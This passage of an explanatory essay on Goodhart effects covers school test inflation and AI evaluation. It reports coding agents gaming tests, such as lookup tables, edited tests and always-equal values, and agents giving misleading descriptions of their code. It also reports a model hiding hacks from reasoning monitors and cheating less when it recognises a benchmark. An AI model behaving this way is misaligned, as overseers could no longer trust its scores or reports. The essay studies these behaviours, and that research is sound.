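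One could try to reuse those random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) does this with the Gumbel-max rule, which adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The method changes the input and generates the text again with the same random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw values consistent with the original text if nobody recorded the numbers.

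The result then depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into choices. Let u be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that runs with the shortcut pass when u is below 0.8 and blocked runs pass when u is below 0.5. The passes that needed the shortcut are those with u between 0.5 and 0.8, which make up 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of all passes with the shortcut. Now suppose that blocked runs instead pass when u is above 0.5. They still pass half the time, so no number of ordinary replays could distinguish this rule from the first, but the passes that needed the shortcut are now those with u below 0.5, a share of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

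Gumbel-max favours the original choice. If a change of input raises the odds of the original token relative to every alternative, the replay always picks that token again. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the observed token more likely than it would otherwise be in the new situation. This can be misleading when a token's meaning depends on its context. If an agent originally chose option "A" and the intervention reorders the options, the method still favours "A", even though "A" now stands for a different action.

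## Which checks show that a measure and its target have come apart?

Replaying a run can explain one suspicious pass. Schools and AI developers more often have a broader question: scores have gone up, so has the target gone up too? In the simple model from the first section,

effect on M = c × (effect on Y) + g × (effect on S)

where S is test-specific effort. Scores alone reveal only the left-hand side. To find out how much of a rise comes from S, we can add a second measure that responds less to S, repeat the test where S cannot help, set a task on which only S can score, or look for S directly in what people or agents do.

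### A second measure that nobody optimised

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS and rewarded or penalised schools based on their results. Scores soon rose sharply. Some of the state's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils across the country. Schools had little reason to prepare for NAEP, because its results had no consequences for them.

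In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how far the gains on KIRIS represented real learning. Fourth-graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while their NAEP scores did not rise. In mathematics, the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times those on NAEP. The difference in reading lasted. According to *Are Kentucky’s KPREP tests starting to inflate*, an article critical of the state's testing, the share of elementary pupils rated proficient in reading rose from 8% in 1993 to 33% in 1998 on KIRIS, and from 23% in 1992 to 29% in 1998 on NAEP. The two tests use different cutoffs for "proficient", so these percentages are not directly comparable. If scores are normally distributed, though, they correspond to a rise of 0.97 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.19 on NAEP.

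To see what such a comparison assumes, call the second measure N and suppose it responds to learning as strongly as M does, but to test-specific effort with a different weight, h. Then

effect on M − effect on N = (g − h) × (effect on S)

The difference is exactly the part of the rise that came from gaming if h is zero, but it is zero if h equals g, however much gaming there was. The second measure therefore must not share the first one's flaws. If both tests had used the same style of question, practice with that style would have raised both scores, and the gains would have looked real.

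The assumption that both measures respond equally to learning can also fail. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* makes this objection to RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a later study that also compared a state test with NAEP. Pupils should improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic one. Kentucky's pupils may likewise have learnt more of their state's curriculum, some of which NAEP did not cover.

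Teachers' accounts suggest this was not the main explanation. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their impressions point to S, though they can't show how large the inflation was.

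A second measure can have its own problems. Kentucky's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the 1998 test left out some pupils with disabilities, which could have raised the average without anyone reading better. Wise (1999) investigated this in *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP*, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports the finding that the gain was as large as originally stated. The analysis used excluded pupils' results on the state's own reading test. NAEP was serving as a check on that same test, but inflation that raised every pupil's state score equally would not affect a comparison between pupils in the same year.

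AI developers face the same problem with reward models. Checking thousands of optimised answers with human judges costs a lot, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model, called the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train and test smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded the scores from both models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

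When the optimisation consisted of generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence here is ln n − (n − 1)/n, choosing from 1,000 answers gives d = 2.4 and choosing from 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The researchers settled on the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened at 60,000.

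Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimisation. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Ordinary random error in the proxy would have slowed the gains in the gold score but never reversed them, so the fall in that score shows that the proxies had more serious faults.

But the experiment can't reveal any fault that the proxy shares with the gold model. If the gold model scored long answers too highly, proxies trained on its labels would have done the same, and both scores would have risen as answers got longer. The fall in the gold score shows how a proxy diverges from the model that labelled its training data, but it doesn't measure how far either model diverges from people's judgements.

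### Retesting where gaming cannot help

Around 2000, some Chicago teachers were changing their pupils' answers on standardised tests. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect this by looking for classes with sudden jumps in scores and improbable answer patterns, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classes each year.

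In spring 2002 the Chicago school district let Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt choose more than 100 classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003). Teachers could not touch the answer sheets. The first group of classes had large gains and suspicious answers, the second had large gains and normal answers, and the third was chosen at random. Scores in the first group fell by more than a full grade level on average, while the other classes kept their gains.

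The comparison classes make the retest evidence convincing. A retest shows the effect of gaming only if it blocks the gaming and changes nothing else, and other things could have lowered the scores. Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count. Classes picked for unusually high scores also tend to score lower the second time, because luck helped some of them the first time. Either effect would also have lowered the scores of honest classes with large gains, but those scores held up.

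A retest detects only the kinds of gaming it prevents. A teacher who never altered an answer sheet but spent months drilling pupils on the same kind of question would have passed the retest.

Developers can check coding agents with hidden tests, since an agent cannot write special cases for inputs it has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might join tables, group rows and filter results separately, while a hidden test did all three in one query.

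The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded that compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

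Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". The name is misleading, because the real compiler also has a 10-point gap. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had built each feature separately and the parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues agree that this was not deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected. The agent can't see the hidden tests, which are also harder than the visible ones. The study has no equivalent of Chicago's comparison classes. Each task comes with a reference program that passes every test, which shows that the hidden tests can be passed but not that they are as easy as the visible ones.

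*Countdown-Code* (2026) deals with this by also checking the code. It counts a program as reward hacking only if it passes the visible tests and a monitor finds either values copied from those tests or a stub that returns a fixed answer.

The gap matters to anyone relying on the visible score, even if most of it is honest failure. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened. This is a newer version of the reward-model result, with visible tests as the proxy and hidden tests in place of the gold model.

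Better visible tests do not always fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Hidden tests can also share a flaw with visible ones, for instance if the same person wrote both and misread the specification.

### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

Another approach is to make honest success impossible, so that a high score can come only from gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They changed a single expected answer in one version, and in the other they added a second test with a different expected answer to the same question, so that no consistent program could pass both. They told agents to follow the specification and counted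 every pass as cheating.

The method requires that no honest solution can pass the altered tests. For the 349 tasks based on real software repositories, Zhong and colleagues ran the original correct solution against the altered tests and dropped any task whose tests it passed. They could not do this for the 103 shorter puzzles, which had no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests after being told not to. Others made the program return different answers on successive calls, or defined a value that counted as equal to any string.

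Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| From "pass all tests" to "stop and report flawed tests" | Puzzles with contradictory tests | 92% → 1% |
| Letting the agent stop and ask for human help | Repository tasks with contradictory tests | 54% → 9% |

The 92% is hard to interpret, because an agent told to pass all tests is partly following instructions when it passes them. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Most of the few remaining passes came from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests, so even here a pass doesn't prove cheating.

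Impossible tasks measure how readily an agent cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, but the share of its ordinary passes that are fake also depends on how often it can succeed honestly. Suppose an agent honestly solves 80% of ordinary tasks and successfully games half of the rest. It will cheat on 50% of impossible tasks, but only 10 of every 90 ordinary passes (11%) will be fake. A weaker agent that honestly solves only 20% and games half of the rest will also cheat on 50% of impossible tasks, but 40 of every 60 ordinary passes (67%) will be fake.

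This may be why the two benchmarks appear to disagree about capable models. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, while Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. A stronger model can be better both at building working software and at cheating on a test that no working software can pass.

Later models cheat less often on some tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. An instruction not to cheat reduced the rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a broader 25-scenario test that also covers tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026)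 reports that rates on this test ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A low cheating rate on a trap task might mean that a model has stopped gaming, or that it recognises the trap. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this by adding one line to a trap task's prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The line was tried on only one trap and the results are tentative, but they suggest that trap tasks could seriously understate how often such a model games its ordinary work.

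A less conspicuous trap keeps the task solvable but adds a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general way to do this so that a program can detect every use of the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to command-line tasks, leaving the solution or the hidden tests where an agent could find them. Whenever the program flags an agent, the agent really did access the planted material, but agents can also cheat in other ways, so the measured rate is a lower limit on how often they cheat.

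### Watching what an agent does and writes

In monitoring, a person or program looks for gaming in the record of each run, so it needs no special task. It assumes that gaming leaves a trace, and that the trace is as common in future runs as it was in the runs used to test the monitor.

The altered tasks in *ImpossibleBench* were a good test of monitors, since nearly every pass was known to be cheating. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. Some of the missed runs contained a plausible excuse. In one, the agent had to stop a program from preferring outdated settings, but a flawed test required the outdated ones. The agent kept that preference, citing "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. People can make the same mistake. The researcher who tested Fable 5.2 at first thought the grader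 had wrongly flagged some solutions as cheating, because the model's descriptions of them sounded fine, but the code differed materially from the descriptions.

Running a large model over every record is also expensive. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a detector with about 14 million parameters, which can run on a laptop and costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of honest runs, the detector caught 83% of the hacks, compared with 71% for a language-model judge on the same cleaned data.

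Both kinds of monitor relied on the agent's written reasoning. The table shows the share of hacks caught at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The judge's figures come from the larger, original set of runs.

| What the monitor could read | Language-model judge | Small detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | 62% | 83% |
| Actions only | 44% | 9% |
| Actions only, after training on actions only | not tested | 23% |

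The detector's 83% may overstate how well it detects hacking. The agents had been told to hack, and a language model had then rewritten their reasoning to remove references to that instruction. The dataset's description mentions this rewriting only for the hacks, so the detector may have partly learnt to recognise the rewriting. That would also help explain why it did so badly without the text. Agents that hack without being told to may also write quite differently.

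False alarms become a problem when gaming is rare. If agents game 200 of 10,000 runs, a detector that flags 83% of gamed runs and 5% of honest ones will flag 166 gamed runs and 490 honest ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged runs were gamed.

### Training that changes what the monitor reads

A monitor that reads reasoning depends on the path

shortcut → reasoning that mentions it → alarm

Training can alter this path if the model's written reasoning itself affects its reward. To estimate how much, Google's developers analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But terms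 related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was hacking less.

The training acted on the model's reasoning, the middle of the path. A model under pressure not to write about shortcuts can either take fewer of them or mention them less, and this model mentioned them less. This is a case of causal Goodhart in which the affected measure is itself a check. Training changed the equation that determines the reasoning from the behaviour, so the reasoning became worse evidence of the behaviour.

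Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts. The figures then work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |

A developer who knew from early tests that the model mentioned 88.8% of its shortcuts would divide the 80.1 mentioned at the end by 0.888 and estimate a total of 90. The developer would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by 10%, when they had risen by 26%. The number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have quadrupled.

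Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run, although it comes from only one pair of runs, which the developers did not set up as a randomised experiment. The developers could detect the change only because they also had the solutions as evidence, which the pressure on the reasoning did not directly affect.

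### Choosing checks when true outcomes are costly

The choice of check depends first on what the developer needs to decide. Developers can use impossible tasks and planted shortcuts to test whether an agent is willing to cheat, without measuring true outcomes. But these tests can't show whether last month's rise in the score reflected a real improvement. For that, the developer needs a second measure or a hidden retest, preferably with a comparison group that had no opportunity to game the score. Monitoring is the only one of these checks that can cover every ordinary run, so it is useful for deciding where to look more closely.

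The developer should also keep at least one check out of training and selection. Hidden tests become part of M once the developer uses their results to choose which program to keep, as do a monitor's alarms once they affect the reward.

True outcomes then go furthest if the developer uses a cheap monitor to decide which runs to examine. Take the 10,000 runs from before, of which agents gamed 200, and suppose experts can examine only 200 runs. A random sample would contain about 4 gamed runs, and the estimated rate of 2% would have a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. Alternatively, the experts could examine 100 of the 656 flagged runs and 100 of the 9,344 others, and calculate

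estimated rate = 0.0656 × (share gamed among flagged runs) + 0.9344 × (share gamed among other runs)

The standard error falls to 0.6 points, about what a random sample of 490 runs would give.

Experts need to examine unflagged runs as well as flagged ones. Most of the known gaming is in flagged runs, but silent shortcuts like those in Google's run would be among the unflagged ones. Even 100 unflagged runs are too few to rule them out. If experts find no gaming in those 100, the true share could still be as high as 3%, which would mean the monitor missed about 280 gamed runs, more than the 166 it caught. In this example, experts would get the most precise estimate by reviewing about 67 flagged runs and 133 unflagged ones.

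## Can an automated grader be made to respond to quality alone?

A developer who finds that a grader's scores no longer track quality may try to repair the grader. For open-ended answers, the grader is often a reward model. People, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

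P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(M_A − M_B)))

where M_A and M_B are the two scores. A lead of one point implies a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points implies 88%.

An automated grader is trained only to predict which answers people choose, whatever their reasons. If the preferred answer is nearly always both more informative and longer, a grader that scores information, one that scores length and one that scores a mix of the two will all predict the choices about equally well. Researchers call an attribute spurious if it accompanies good answers without making them better. Bullet points, polite openings and flattery can all be spurious. If a developer trains a language model to raise its score from a grader that rewards length, the model may learn to write longer answers that contain no more information.

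### Changing one attribute at a time

Suppose we want to know whether a particular grader rewards length itself. Let T = 1 for a long answer and T = 0 for a short one, and let M(1) and M(0) be the grader's scores for a long and a short version of the same answer that are otherwise identical. The average effect of length on the score is E[M(1) − M(0)].

Comparing the long answers in a dataset with the short ones instead gives E[M | T = 1] − E[M | T = 0]. Suppose 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are accurate, and the grader gives one point for accuracy and nothing for length. Long answers then average 0.8 and short ones 0.4, so length appears to add 0.4 points even though it has no effect on the score.

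The obvious solution is to have a language model rewrite each answer at a different length, but it will usually change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice:

1. Ask a language model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten version.
3. Score the two rewrites and ignore the original's score. Subtract the score of the rewrite without the attribute from the score of the rewrite with it.
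4. Average these differences over many answers.

One example is a film review full of typos that begins with "It". A reward model scored the review −7.6. GPT-4o, asked to make it start with a consonant, also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then restored the "It", and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, correctly gives an effect of zero.

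The unwanted changes cancel on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the attribute's effect. Correcting typos fits these conditions well. But if the language model adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, RATE's estimate of the effect of length will include the effect of headings.

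Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they knew the true effect was near zero. In one test, they added more and more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. RATE's estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel stayed near zero, while the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite became increasingly wrong. In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the grader and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. RATE's estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero, however strongly length was correlated with positive sentiment.

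Reber and colleagues then examined three leading reward models of the time: FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They concluded that the supposed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. NCSOFT had designed OffsetBias to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length, but RATE's estimates suggested that it had improved less than it appeared to and might now penalise complexity. These results date from October 2024 and cover only three models, so they don't settle whether current graders reward length. Reber and colleagues also note that RATE does not show how a language model trained on the scores will behave.

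### When length is part of quality

Padding and useful detail both make an answer longer, but a good grader should reward only the detail. "Longer" is therefore an ill-defined treatment, like "more effort" in the first section. In one of RATE's examples, GPT-4o lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding an explanation to the phrase "Smaller form factors available". ArmoRM gave the long rewrite 0.174 and the short one 0.163. That difference could be a reward for length or a deserved reward for the explanation.

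A grader is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute would leave every answer's score unchanged, so that M(1) = M(0). An average effect of zero is not enough, because a grader could reward length in history answers and penalise it equally in arithmetic. It is sensible to require counterfactual invariance for padding, but not for every change that makes an answer longer.

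Invariance also differs from a lack of correlation. In the earlier example, the grader that scores only accuracy is invariant to length, although long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.4. Deducting 0.4 points from every long answer would make the averages equal, but an accurate long answer would then score 0.6 and an accurate short one 1. Equal average scores for long and short answers can therefore be a sign of bias.

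### Crome: training on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a training method called Crome. It adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the human preference data. Some differ in a quality attribute and have a clear winner, and others are ties:

1. For each question, a language model, which they call the oracle, lists about five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or conciseness.
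2. The oracle improves one attribute of a weak answer, or worsens one attribute of a strong answer. The version that is better on that attribute counts as the winner.
3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and mark them as ties, because neither answer is any use there.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

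The tied pairs are meant to keep the reward model from favouring attributes that change along with quality. If an edit makes an answer both clearer and longer, training on the pair in which the edited answer wins might teach the model to favour length. The same two answers tie when paired with an unrelated question, so the longer one gets no preference there. But a reward model could learn to treat all irrelevant answers alike and still reward length in relevant ones.

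The 2026 version of Srivastava and colleagues' paper compares Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs containing answers to other questions. All three start from the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, and reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing.

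| Accuracy (%) | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety questions | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |

These reward models compare two answers directly. When each answer gets its own score instead, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.0. On RewardBench 2, Crome is worse than RRM at judging mathematics and precise instruction-following. The extra data alone does not explain Crome's lead on RewardBench, since giving RRM 50% more examples barely changed its accuracy.

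Crome also led to better answers when the researchers used it for optimisation. They generated several answers to each question and had each reward model select one. With 4 candidates, GPT-4 judged Crome's selection better than the standard model's in 28% of cases and worse in 14%. With 32 candidates, this rose to 45% and 22%, so the ratio stayed at about two to one. The researchers also trained a language model on pairs ranked by each reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 59.9% with Crome, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the standard model.

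The results for harmful requests are less encouraging. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the rate of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, so Crome slowed the increase but did not prevent it.

### How causal are Crome's attributes?

The "causal" attributes are only those that the oracle lists. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version, and they give some evidence that the lists are reasonable. For 50 questions, the lists from two different oracles matched on 70% to 74% of the attributes, as judged by two other language models. But models can produce matching lists because they share a mistake. Training on edits to five usually irrelevant attributes, including emoji and formatting, gave much lower accuracy, so the oracle's choice of attributes matters. Crome also scored 2.9 points higher on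 RewardBench than its own oracle when used as a grader, which suggests it does more than copy the oracle's judgements. However, to establish that an attribute causes people's preferences, researchers would have to change it and ask people to judge the result.

The edits are also imperfect. The 2025 version includes a theorem that data like Crome's can reveal the true causes of quality, but the theorem assumes that each edit changes exactly one quality attribute and that quality attributes do not affect spurious ones. The same version mentions length changing with clarity, which violates the second assumption. The 2026 version calls the causal model conceptual and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

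Srivastava and colleagues checked the edited answers for two familiar problems, length and sycophancy. The edits changed length by less than the answers in the original pairs differed, and a language model's sycophancy ratings barely changed. These results are reassuring about those two attributes, but they don't test Crome's main attraction, which is that it should also work for spurious attributes nobody has thought of.

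To see what the ties contribute, Srivastava and colleagues trained versions of Crome with different kinds. The table gives each version's gain over RRM, in percentage points:

| Artificial pairs used | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a winner only | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Also ties under unrelated questions (standard Crome) | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Also ties between an answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
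| Also ties between answers edited to match in quality | +3.4 | +12.5 |

These figures do not support Srivastava and colleagues' claim that adding every kind of tie improves on using only pairs with a winner. The ties in standard Crome raised ordinary accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy on reWordBench, which tests resistance to irrelevant changes. Most of Crome's gain on that benchmark came from the pairs with a winner.

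Crome's test for length bias is also hard to interpret. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was at least 100 tokens shorter, Crome picked the better answer 83.2% of the time and the standard model 63.5%. Some of these short answers are probably refusals of harmful requests, so part of the gap may come from Crome's higher accuracy on safety questions.

### CausalRM: separating factors inside the model

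*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a method that does not need edited answers. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers before scoring it. CausalRM splits the information in those numbers into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. During training, a second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the rest of the model learns to make those predictions fail. A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, and the two parts together must be enough to reconstruct the original numbers.

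Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with a standard reward model, with GoalRM, which learns to represent goals, and with InfoRM, which limits information in a similar way but has no split. For mathematics, they then trained a language model on each reward model's scores and measured how often its final answers were correct. The table gives averages for GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks closest to the training data:

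| Reward model | Picks the better solution (%) | Correct answers after training on its scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 66.9 |
| Standard | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard model at picking the better solution, yet training on its scores did severe damage. As training continued, InfoRM's scores diverged sharply from true accuracy, while CausalRM's scores and true accuracy kept moving together. On five less familiar mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with CausalRM answered 89.6% of questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for the one trained with GoalRM. In dialogue, the AI judge Qwen3-Max preferred the CausalRM-trained model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the GoalRM-trained model's in 16%. These gains are useful, but they don't show that CausalRM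 has found the causes of quality.

The training objective uses only people's choices, so the grader cannot learn from it which attributes are spurious. Training puts whatever predicts those choices into the causal part, so a spurious attribute that predicts them well should end up there too.

Yang and colleagues' own test of spurious phrasing shows the difficulty. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. Only the preferred answer has the phrase in 64% of pairs, and both or neither have it in 32%. A grader that looked only for the phrase, and guessed when it was in both answers or neither, would be right 80% of the time (64% plus half of 32%). The training objective therefore strongly favours relying on the phrase.

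The researchers then added the phrase at random to 30% of the test answers. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. Because they inserted the phrase themselves, this is good evidence that CausalRM resists it. But InfoRM achieved most of the improvement without a split, so the limit on information probably accounts for much of it.

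Their evidence about length is weaker. They grouped preferred mathematical solutions by length and found that CausalRM's average score hardly varied between groups, while the other models gave lower scores to longer solutions. The groups contained different solutions, so this comparison can't establish counterfactual invariance. Rewriting the same solutions at different lengths, as RATE does, would be a better test.

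Another approach changes a reward model after it has been trained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with a chosen spurious attribute, then adjusts them to estimate what two answers would score if they were equal in that attribute. This intervenes on the grader itself, but the neurons are chosen only by correlation. They may also carry information about quality, which the adjustment could remove.

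### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model that stops rewarding one spurious attribute may still reward others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores, with and without a penalty for each token the model wrote. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest level, the results changed as follows:

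| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the model from hedging, and that reward models tend to score answers without hedges as more confident.

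They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or reduces quality, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. This is because training produces new answers, which depend on the language model being trained. One model might respond to a length penalty by cutting repetition, and another by cutting necessary qualifications. The score would be the same in both cases because it is computed on the same old answers.

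Removing a correlation can mislead in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts finished scores for length. On AlpacaEval questions, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four most advanced models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of those models this same-question correlation was stronger than before the adjustment.

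Their survey of 30 published corrections includes Crome, RRM and ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length. None of the 30 came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Crome did improve the language model trained on its rankings, but the researchers tested only one model, gave no margin of error for that result and, of the model's other behaviours, measured only length and refusals. The survey does not cover CausalRM. Crome and CausalRM used different base models and mostly different benchmarks, so we cannot tell from their published gains which is better.

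ODIN shows why independent tests are useful. Its developers reported better answers at the same length, but one later team found no advantage over an uncorrected reward model and another found a lower win rate. Srivastava and colleagues also found a lower win rate, 41.5% compared with 52.4%, with answers about half as long. The set-ups differed. Lamparth and colleagues also caution that at least one of the later teams may not have reproduced ODIN properly.

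Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising a language model against both the original and the corrected reward model, and repeating this from at least two different starting models. Developers should then compare the true quality of the new answers, along with their length, confidence and sycophancy. A correction that passes these checks may still have strengthened a bias that nobody measured.

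## Is a model pursuing the intended goal or the grader's approval?

Even if a grader responded only to quality, a high score would not show why a model did well. The model may be doing what its developers intend, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a well-known case from a video game. Researchers rewarded a learning agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent's play looked perfect, but it had learnt to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

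Suppose a language model believes that the grader rewards behaviour G and that the developers want behaviour D. A model that follows its developers does D, and one that follows its grader does G. As long as G and D are the same, both models act identically, and more data of that kind can't tell them apart. The two motives are observationally equivalent, like the two equation systems in the first section that fitted the same data but disagreed about interventions. To find out which motive a model has, someone has to make G and D differ and see which one the model does.

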